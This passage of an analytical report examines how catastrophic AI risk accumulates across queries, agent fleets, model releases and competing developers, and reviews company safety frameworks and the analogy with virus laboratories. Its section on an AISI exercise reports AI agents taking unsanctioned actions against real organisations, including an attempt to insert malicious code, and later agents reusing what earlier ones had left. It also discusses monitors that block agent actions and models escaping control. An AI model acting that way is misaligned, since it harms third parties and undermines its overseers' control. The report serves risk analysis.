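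The reply also questions the yearly risk of 0.1% that the economist Nicholas Stern used, because another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought it at least ten times too high. If Stern's rate and a rate ten times lower are equally likely to be right, humanity can expect to last 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. Averaging the two rates first would give only about 1,800 years. The low rate has more influence on the first figure because humanity lasts much longer if that rate is correct. This argument is sound, but it makes the expected future longer by giving weight to the hopeful cases, and a critic may ask what evidence supports them.

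*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that leading estimates of the value of safety work are too high. One mistake is to confuse the risk in one century with the cumulative risk over the whole future. Reducing the risk in a single century by a millionth of a percentage point is a tiny change. Reducing the cumulative risk over a billion years, or 10 million centuries, by the same amount is a vast achievement if the risk would otherwise stay high. Raising the chance of survival from practically zero to one in 100 million requires an average risk of about 1 in 540,000 per century, which a project that lowers the risk only in this century cannot achieve.

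### Whether faster growth raises the total

Economists have tried to work out when the risk might fall by itself. The main model is in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a working paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (current version January 2026). The paper distinguishes *state risk*, which lasts as long as society stays at a given level of technology, from *transition risk*, which comes from moving to a new level. Faster growth reduces state risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. It does not change transition risk as long as that risk depends only on how far technology advances.

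For example, suppose society must pass through a dangerous stage with a state risk of 1% a year and a total transition hazard of 0.5. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total hazard is 1.5 and the cumulative risk is 78%. If growth is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years, the hazard is 1.0 and the risk is 63%. Faster growth lowers the cumulative risk only if the danger ends. If the last stage carries a permanent risk of 1% a year, the total hazard grows without limit, and faster growth only brings the danger forward.

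Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect the danger to end. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and survival becomes worth more to them, so they spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and fall later. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a similar mechanism. A planner who acts for society will accept very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth, if people's satisfaction from extra consumption falls off quickly enough, but far more if it falls off slowly. The paper also considers a world in which nobody reduces the risk. Extinction is then certain whether the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption or levels off at a fixed maximum, because the hazard summed over time is infinite in both cases.

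The optimistic result depends on governments acting on the public's growing wish for safety, which they might not do in a world of competing countries and companies. The result is also weaker if safety depends on research that takes time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which applies the two kinds of risk to AI development, slower progress adds state risk but gives researchers longer to learn how to prevent a catastrophe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a year of safety research cuts all later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. Its baseline is a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development is not slowed, or a cumulative hazard of 1.39. If the extra year came before any of the danger, the hazard would fall to 0.50 and the risk to 39%. In practice, some state risk would accumulate during the delay, so the benefit would be smaller.

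Three quarters of the hazard in that baseline falls in the last three months of a rapid takeoff, when AI capabilities climb fastest. On these assumptions, slowing down at the end is worth much more than slowing down now, but that conclusion comes from the modellers' choice of when the danger occurs.

### Estimates for AI

The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and covers only the takeoff period. Much lower estimates came from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. Estimates were also much lower in a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for specialists and *superforecasters*, people with strong forecasting records.

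| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | existential catastrophe from AI | next 100 years | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | human extinction from AI | to 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | human extinction from AI | to 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | next 100 years | 5% (median) |
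| AI Futures Project, as used in 2026 models | catastrophe during AI takeoff | takeoff period only | 75% |

The surveys predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would answer now. The events also differ, since humanity could permanently lose power without dying out.

The 2023 survey supports the common objection that all these numbers are guesses. Different groups answered two versions of a question. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI in general as the cause, but 10% when it specified that humans had failed to control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Evidently few people had a settled figure in mind.

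There is also no agreed way to combine the guesses. The simple average of 0.38% and 10% is 5.2%, nearly all of which comes from the higher figure. Averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, as many forecasters prefer, gives 2.0%, and the difference could change whether a policy is justified.

The guesses still matter, because anyone deciding how much to spend on safety implicitly assumes a number, even if they refuse to give one. The table does not cover the risk after its periods end. If Ord's 10% comes from a single transition to advanced AI, the total stays at 10%. If the same risk recurs every century, the total reaches 41% over five centuries.

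## How risk accumulates across AI agents, releases and developers

Each expert estimate of AI risk is one figure for a century or a takeoff period, so it does not show which activities the risk comes from. The risk could come from the billions of queries that users send to AI models, the thousands of *agents* (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) that companies run, or the new models that competing developers keep releasing. Researchers have measured how often some failures happen in these activities, but none of the measured failures was a catastrophe.

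### Rare answers among billions of queries

A developer usually tests a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing it. A model that gives a dangerous answer to 1 query in a million will probably pass such a test, then give about a thousand dangerous answers for every billion queries from the public.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses in one test may still work once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance that a query works its *elicitation probability*. Measuring it gives a tester much more information than recording one pass or failure per query.

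Let p be the highest elicitation probability among n queries. This probability usually rises with n, and Jones and colleagues found that −ln p (ln is the natural logarithm) tends to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The tester estimates that factor from the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, then uses it to forecast p for much larger numbers of queries.

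Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability p of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast assumes that it falls by a third of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query gets a dangerous answer |
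|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

The usual compounding formula gives the chance of at least one dangerous answer, using a different p for each query. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query has a high probability of producing one.

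They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 computer-generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the settings they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 3,000). The method usually erred on the side of caution, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the test queries.

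Jones and colleagues also had an AI model generate 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as one that makes a model a health assistant. They gave the same model these instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would give it more power or keep it running. Their forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose that answer were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in a real task.

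Their longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. They expect the method to work for a millionfold increase, from 1,000 queries to a billion, but could not check this. A small test can also miss the danger. If 1 query in 10,000 has a 10% elicitation probability and all the others have none, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including no dangerous query. The tester would then have only zeros to extrapolate from, yet 100,000 queries would have a 63% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. The method also relies on the public sending the same kinds of queries as the testers, but attackers change their approach when they learn what works.

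### Unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs, or 8%. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

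| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (95% upper bound about 7%) |

Multiplying the 8% by the number of agents in ordinary use would not give a reliable estimate, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some correctly set-up runs too. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

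The runs were also not independent. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent left accounts, files and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. The 10 runs are therefore weaker evidence about the underlying rate than 10 unrelated failures would be. They also show that stopping a run does not always end the danger it created.

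### Thirty thousand agents at once

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Over a year, that is

30,000 × 8,760 hours = 263 million agent-hours

If each agent-hour carried a 1 in a billion risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year with 263 million agent-hours would be 1 − exp(−0.263), or 23%. Aviation uses the same 1 in a billion limit per flight hour for a single failure condition.

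| Risk of catastrophe per agent-hour | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 93% |
| 1 in a billion | 23% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.3% |

To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the risk per agent-hour would have to be below about 1 in 26 billion. If the company ran ten times as many agents, that limit would be ten times lower. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the risk per agent-hour. It may be far lower than any figure in the table, since most of the work is ordinary programming and research.

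Anthropic measures smaller failures. Its monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 1 in 47,000 of them, or roughly 21,000. A separate system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those are passed on to a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000.

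Many blocked decisions may be trivial, so this rate does not measure the chance of a catastrophe. But the numbers are large enough for the company to notice within days if the rate changes, and Feynman saw the same use in near failures of the shuttle's engines. The monitor can only block actions that it recognises as dangerous, so a falling rate could mean that the agents are safer or that their misbehaviour is harder to spot.

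A large fleet of agents accumulates operating hours quickly. At Anthropic's August level of agent use, it would take about 11 years to reach the three billion safe hours needed to support a claim that the risk is 1 in a billion per hour, compared with 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 airliners. But Anthropic will replace its models many times in those 11 years, and a safe record for one model is only indirect evidence about the next.

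Most of the agents are copies of a few models, so one flaw could affect thousands of them on the same day. As with other linked risks, this makes a year without any catastrophe more likely than the 77% implied by the table, if the average risk is the same. It also means that a safeguard designed to stop one agent might have to stop hundreds at once.

### New releases and old copies

Each new model may have a dangerous flaw that its developer did not find, and the risk from such a flaw grows the longer the model stays in use. Suppose a developer releases 40 models over ten years. Each has an independent 2% chance of a hidden flaw, and a flawed model has a 5% chance per month of causing a catastrophe while people can use it.

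| How long each model stays available | Risk per release | Total risk from 40 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.29% | 11% |
| 12 months | 0.92% | 31% |
| For ever | 2% | 55% |

In the top row, each model replaces the one before it. In the middle row, new models join older ones, with about four available at any time. The bottom row describes models with open *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model, and the developer cannot take it back. The 55% is too high if people stop using old models or build defences against them, because the monthly risk would then fall over time.

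The table also assumes that flaws are independent. If either all 40 models had the same flaw or none did, the total risk could not exceed 2%. Flaws in successive models from one developer are probably partly correlated, because the developer reuses much of its method but also adds new abilities.

When a company withdraws a model that runs only on its own servers, users can no longer get new dangerous answers from it and its agents stop work. Several other risks remain:

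- People keep any dangerous instructions they have already received.
- Accounts, messages and software that agents left on other people's systems stay there until someone finds them. AISI worked with GitHub, the site where much of the activity took place, to remove what its agents had left.
- Anyone who stole the weights can go on using them.
- Other developers can build a similar model from the published method.

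Withdrawing a model works best when its flaw has not yet caused harm. The developer also has to find the flaw while the model is still in use, so replacing models more slowly gives the developer more time to do so but exposes the public for longer.

### One developer or ten

If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The tenth developer adds almost as much risk as the first: 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.

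The result is very different when each developer's risk is high. Krueger had argued that one developer should account for roughly a third to a tenth of the total, because there are between three and ten leading AI companies. One reader replied with a model in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first such AI decides the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of being safe, in which case it prevents dangerous ones from following. With N developers, the chance of catastrophe is

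0.9 × (1 − 0.2^N)

This gives 72% for one developer, 86.4% for two and 89.3% for three. The third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points, and adding more developers can never raise the risk above 90%. Krueger accepted the point and noted that his simpler calculation is more accurate when the risks are small. If each developer had a 1% chance of building such an AI instead of 80%, the totals would be 0.9%, 1.8% and 2.7%, and the third would add nearly as much as the first.

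In the reader's model, each of the three developers could truthfully claim that leaving the field would reduce the risk by only 2.9 points. These reductions add up to 8.6 points, but the risk would fall by 89.3 points if all three left. Adding up the developers' separate contributions leaves out most of the risk because any two of them would create almost as much risk as all three.

The 90% ceiling depends on the assumption that the first powerful AI determines the outcome. If each developer's AI instead had an independent 72% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 92% for two developers and 98% for three. Even a safe first AI might be unable to stop a dangerous second one, or its owners might refuse to use it to do so.

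### When every developer has the same flaw

Leading developers train their models in similar ways. If that common method is unsafe, several of them could fail for the same reason. Let s be the chance that the method is unsafe and a the chance that any one developer then causes a catastrophe. With N developers, the total risk is

s × [1 − (1 − a)^N]

The table compares three cases in which a single developer always has a 1% risk.

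| Developers | Independent risks | Method has a 10% chance of being unsafe, then 10% risk each | Method has a 1% chance of being unsafe, then certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

In the last column, extra developers add no risk directly, but they could still add a great deal by speeding up the race. Suppose a lone developer faces a 10% risk and would spend a year on safety research before going ahead. If that year cuts the hazard to 36% of what it was, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, the risk falls to 3.7%. If the presence of a rival using the same method persuades the developer to skip the year, the risk goes back up to 10%. Counting only the accidents that the rival itself might cause would miss this increase.

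A developer that discovers a shared flaw through a minor failure can also reduce the risk by warning the others. This requires developers to report failures and pause long enough to learn from them, which competition discourages. AISI's results suggest that flaws are only partly shared, because the rate of unsanctioned action was seven times higher for one company's model than for the other's. The size of that difference is very uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Sol had one failed run and later agents reused what an earlier one had left.

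### The dispute over virus laboratories

Biologists have had a similar argument about laboratories that alter bird flu viruses to learn which mutations let them spread through the air between mammals. A worker who caught such a virus could start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated this risk from accident records and models of how flu spreads. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had reported 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. The models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Multiplying the two gave a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

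Records from one US government institute gave a much higher figure. Its workers had 3 accidental infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1 per 100 full-time years. This implies a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year. A laboratory with ten full-time workers would have a risk of 0.5% to 6% a year, at least fifty times the estimate from the national records.

The possible death toll was also very uncertain. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected the range from between 2 million and 1.4 billion deaths to between 20 million and 1.6 billion. Using the corrected range and the national records, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

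Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated that a research programme of ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. If each laboratory-year carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, the programme's total chance would be about 1% to 10%. They also warned that published genetic sequences make it easier for less regulated laboratories to repeat the work. A laboratory's own safety record therefore does not reflect all the risk its research creates, and the same is true of a developer who publishes model weights.

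Ron Fouchier, who ran one of the laboratories in the dispute, objected that historical averages ignored his precautions. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he reasoned that because none of the reported infections involved a virus, the rate for viruses was less than 1 per 70,000 worker-years. He then lowered this estimate for each precaution. The table applies his factors to a laboratory with ten workers and uses the upper end of his range.

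| Step | Effect on the risk | Yearly risk for the laboratory, less than |
|---|---|---|
| Infection of one of ten workers, from national records | | 1 in 7,000 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | divided by 10 | 1 in 70,000 |
| Vaccination | reduced by 65% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | reduced by 80% | 1 in 1 million |
| Spread to other people, before precautions | 60% chance | 1 in 1.7 million |
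| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | divided by 100 | 1 in 170 million |
| Quarantine | divided by 100 | 1 in 17 billion |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | divided by 2 | 1 in 33 billion |

Fouchier called a risk of once in 33 billion years negligible. That risk is about 30 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate, although both used the same national records.

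Fouchier's calculation is weakest where it treats the precautions as independent. Drugs and quarantine, which together are supposed to cut the risk by a factor of 500, both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, those workers would get neither, and the combined reduction would be only about tenfold. The division by 10 for cabinets and training was also his own assumption. And since zero infections in 70,000 worker-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 70,000, his starting figure could be too low by a factor of three.

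These corrections would raise the figure a few hundredfold, but it would still be tiny. The chance that the whole argument is wrong matters more. Someone who was 99% sure of Fouchier's figure, but thought there was a 1% chance that his laboratory's risk was 0.01% a year, should put the risk at about 1 in a million a year, over 30,000 times his estimate.

Klotz (2019) gave a reason for such doubt in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*. Human error caused 67% of the incidents in one set of American reports and 79% in another, and Klotz argued that better laboratory design would not prevent it. He put the chance of a release from at least one of 14 laboratories within five years at 16%, and the chance that a release would start a pandemic at perhaps 15%, which gives a pandemic risk of about 2.5% over the five years. Fouchier could cite a decade of such studies without a recorded infection,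 but even if all 14 laboratories had worked throughout that decade, those 140 laboratory-years would give an upper bound of only about 2% per laboratory per year, which is ten times the rate that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

A worldwide total also has to include deliberate misuse and the laboratories that accident records leave out. *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in American research would cause a pandemic. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result was 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or 1.6% to 55% over a century if the rate stays constant.

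Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated what would happen after one laboratory worker caught a virus similar to the original strain of Covid-19. Without routine testing, the chance of an outbreak of at least 50 people was 42%. One test a week, with 80% sensitivity and isolation a day later, cut this to 20%. Weekly testing at every laboratory would therefore cut the total risk by about half, but doubling the number of laboratories would cancel the gain. In 2023, 51 laboratories at the highest biosafety level were operating, and 18 more were planned or under construction.

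## Company rules that count only added risk

An AI developer controls only its own share of the total risk, so many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a stated baseline. They explain how they do this in a *safety framework*, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The approach makes sense when a model duplicates something harmless or widely available. For example, a model that repeats a chemistry textbook gives a poisoner no new information. But the result depends on the baseline a company picks, and some companies use their competitors' models as the baseline.

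### How the baseline decides the result

Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack is 10 units in a world without modern AI. A company's last model raised it to 13, and a competitor's poorly protected model then raised it to 16. The company, whose rule is to add no more than 2 units, now wants to release a model that would raise the risk to 17.

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Added by the new model | Result |
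|---|---|---|---|
| A world without modern AI | 10 | 7 | fails |
| The company's own last model | 13 | 4 | fails |
| The riskiest model on the market | 16 | 1 | passes |

If the company releases the model, the risk is 17 units whichever row it used.

Under the same rule, ten releases that each add 1 unit to the latest baseline all pass, and the total since the first baseline is 10. This risk creep happens because each release becomes the baseline for the next. If reviewers had kept the first baseline and counted everything released since, the third release would have shown 3 units and failed, and the total would have stopped at 2.

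If each unit adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe, and one model is released each year, the yearly risk from these models rises from 0.1% in the first year to 1% in the tenth. The chance of at least one catastrophe in those ten years is 5.4%. If releases then stopped but people kept using the models, the chance over the next ten years would be 9.6%.

A fixed baseline does not by itself limit the total risk. If ten companies each compare their own model with the world of 2023, and each model adds 1 unit of accident risk, all ten pass and the total is again 10. To limit the total, someone has to count the risk from all the models together.

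In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) describe two main baselines for measuring a model's added risk. A *pre-AI* baseline could be a world with only 2023-level technology, while a *post-AI* baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. They warn that with post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that companies state their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it gets that high.

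*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, also warns that marginal assessments may allow "risk creep". It adds that an irresponsible company could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

### What six companies have written

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues reviewed the frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a paper for GovAI, a research group in London. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond that from competitors' models. These six were the companies that the Frontier Model Forum listed as members that June.

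| Company | Wording of | What the company compares a new model with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | a competitor's highly capable model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | May 2025, since replaced | a competitor's model that has passed, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security |
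| Meta | February 2025 | existing tools, including other companies' models |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | available tools and information, including open-weights models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | public research and existing tools |

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic, which said explicitly that they might lower their safeguards because of a competitor. It is weakest for Amazon, because it is unclear whether its term "existing tools" includes other models.

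OpenAI attached the most conditions to lowering its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that another developer has a model with what OpenAI calls High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support its claim.

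These conditions come from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026 the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on its duties under Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework says that the two may define catastrophic risk differently and that the company will continue to develop the older one.

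In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence from the September version, which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced. It kept a provision that lets it apply weaker security to a model no more capable than others on the market. The announcement includes an April 2026 update, so the September wording may not be the latest.

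Meta's test has a different weakness. It treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose two companies each release a model that would be enough for an attack. The attack could still happen if either model were missing, so on a literal reading neither is critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

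Regulators in other industries also compare new risks with existing ones, but seldom in this way. In European transport, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. American nuclear regulators let a plant add less risk when its total is already high. By contrast, when a company's baseline is the riskiest model on the market, a high total leaves the company more room, because its own contribution looks smaller. Williams and colleagues found the closest parallel in virus research, where reviewers may worry less about one more laboratory working on a virus that others already hold, but virus laboratories are strictly regulated.

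### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The only competitor-related exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would consult governments.

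In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because the added risk from its models would be "small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act. The Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic also promised to remain more cautious than the other developer.

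Anthropic (2026) replaced all this on 24 February 2026 with what it called a comprehensive rewrite. The latest text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic describes its earlier policy as a commitment to reduce its own absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. This description omits the exception that the policy had included since October 2024.

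Under the new text, Anthropic commits to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if it appears alongside a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
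- **Every relevant competitor has strong safety measures.** It will delay until its own measures match or exceed theirs.

If even one competitor with such a model has weak safeguards, neither commitment applies. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

These rules may soon matter. In an updated stock-market filing, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated progress, though none of its current models had, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company was also considering changing the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models.

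Anthropic's policy now also requires it to publish a report every three to six months on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If it finds that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must explain what it knows about their models and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy cannot approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, must also agree.

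Anthropic still uses fixed baselines. To decide whether a model could replace rare experts in developing new biological weapons, it compares a world with that model to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It can therefore conclude that a model is dangerous by the 2023 standard and still release it because competitors' models are dangerous too. Readers of its reports would learn that the total risk was high, but no level of total risk would automatically stop a release.

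Critics object mainly to the loss of the old promise to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 blog post by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, including that the rewrite abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. This is largely right. Anthropic still commits unilaterally to delay when it is ahead, but that commitment lapses once a competitor catches up.

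### The companies' case

Anthropic mainly argues that the public cares about the total risk from all AI systems, which no single developer controls. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

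OpenAI makes the narrower claim that once a dangerous model without safeguards is available, safeguards on its own models can reduce the risk only so far. Strict safeguards also take money and time, which gives companies a commercial reason to relax them, though none of the six frameworks mentions this incentive. Williams and colleagues point out that stricter standards can also benefit a company commercially, because some customers and staff prefer one with a good safety record.

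Another reason to use marginal risk is that it is easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody has good evidence for the absolute risk from a model. It is easier to test whether people complete a dangerous task more often with the model than without it. This doesn't justify using a competitor's model as the baseline, however, since testers can run the same experiment with 2023 tools as the baseline.

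The Frontier Model Forum adds two objections to fixed baselines. They could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards, and they don't account for changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, for example, comparing today's risk with 2023's would attribute the resulting increase to the models.

Anthropic's chief executive goes further and argues that a careful company can have negative marginal risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) compares the present with a world in which Anthropic did not exist, and says that Anthropic's safety methods and example lead other companies to improve. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.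 He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

Whether the total falls depends on the size of these effects. Suppose the other companies create 30 units of risk and Anthropic's own models add 2. The total then falls only if Anthropic's example reduces the others' risk by more than 2 units, or about 7%. If its presence also speeds up the race enough to add 3 units, the reduction must be more than 5. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Amodei's evidence is his own experience. He now argues that the industry must slow down, and proposes legislation to slow it.

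### When lower safeguards would leave the total unchanged

A company that wants to match a less careful competitor must judge that the competitor's model is dangerous enough to count, that its safeguards are weaker, and that following suit would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think companies could easily get each of these judgements wrong. If a company has an 80% chance of being right on each, and its errors are independent, it has about a 51% chance of being right on all three.

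Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Competitors' safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them confidential and outsiders cannot detect all of them by observing a model. Developers have sometimes evaluated each other's models, which helps but is not routine.

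The third judgement depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, the companies' reasoning holds if attackers already know about the weakest model and can easily switch to it. Suppose three companies each block 99% of misuse attempts, and attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on each company's models. If one company weakens its safeguards and blocks only 90%, the other two could drop to 91% and still block more than the first.

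| Attackers who switch to the weakest model | Successful attempts if only one company is weak | Successful attempts if the other two follow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 280 |
| Half | 210 | 290 |
| All | 300 | 300 |

If all the attackers switch, the other two companies' safeguards make no difference. If none switch, following the weak company more than doubles the number of successful attempts. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should rule out lower safeguards in the first two cases, but OpenAI would have to know how many attackers had switched. Some attackers may not have heard of the weaker model, or may find it hard to use, especially if they have to run an open model on their own computers.

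Even the last row assumes that attackers gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because one model may be good at a step where another fails.

Accidents are more likely to increase with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues give examples such as bad health advice and help with suicide. If a company with 10 million users has weak safeguards against these and one with 100 million users adopts the same safeguards, the number of people exposed rises from 10 million to 110 million.

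They are most doubtful about loss of control. If one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second could double the probability of an escape. The increase might be smaller if both models have the same flaw, as with other linked risks among developers. But escaped models might also amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which could make the combined danger greater than the sum of the separate risks.

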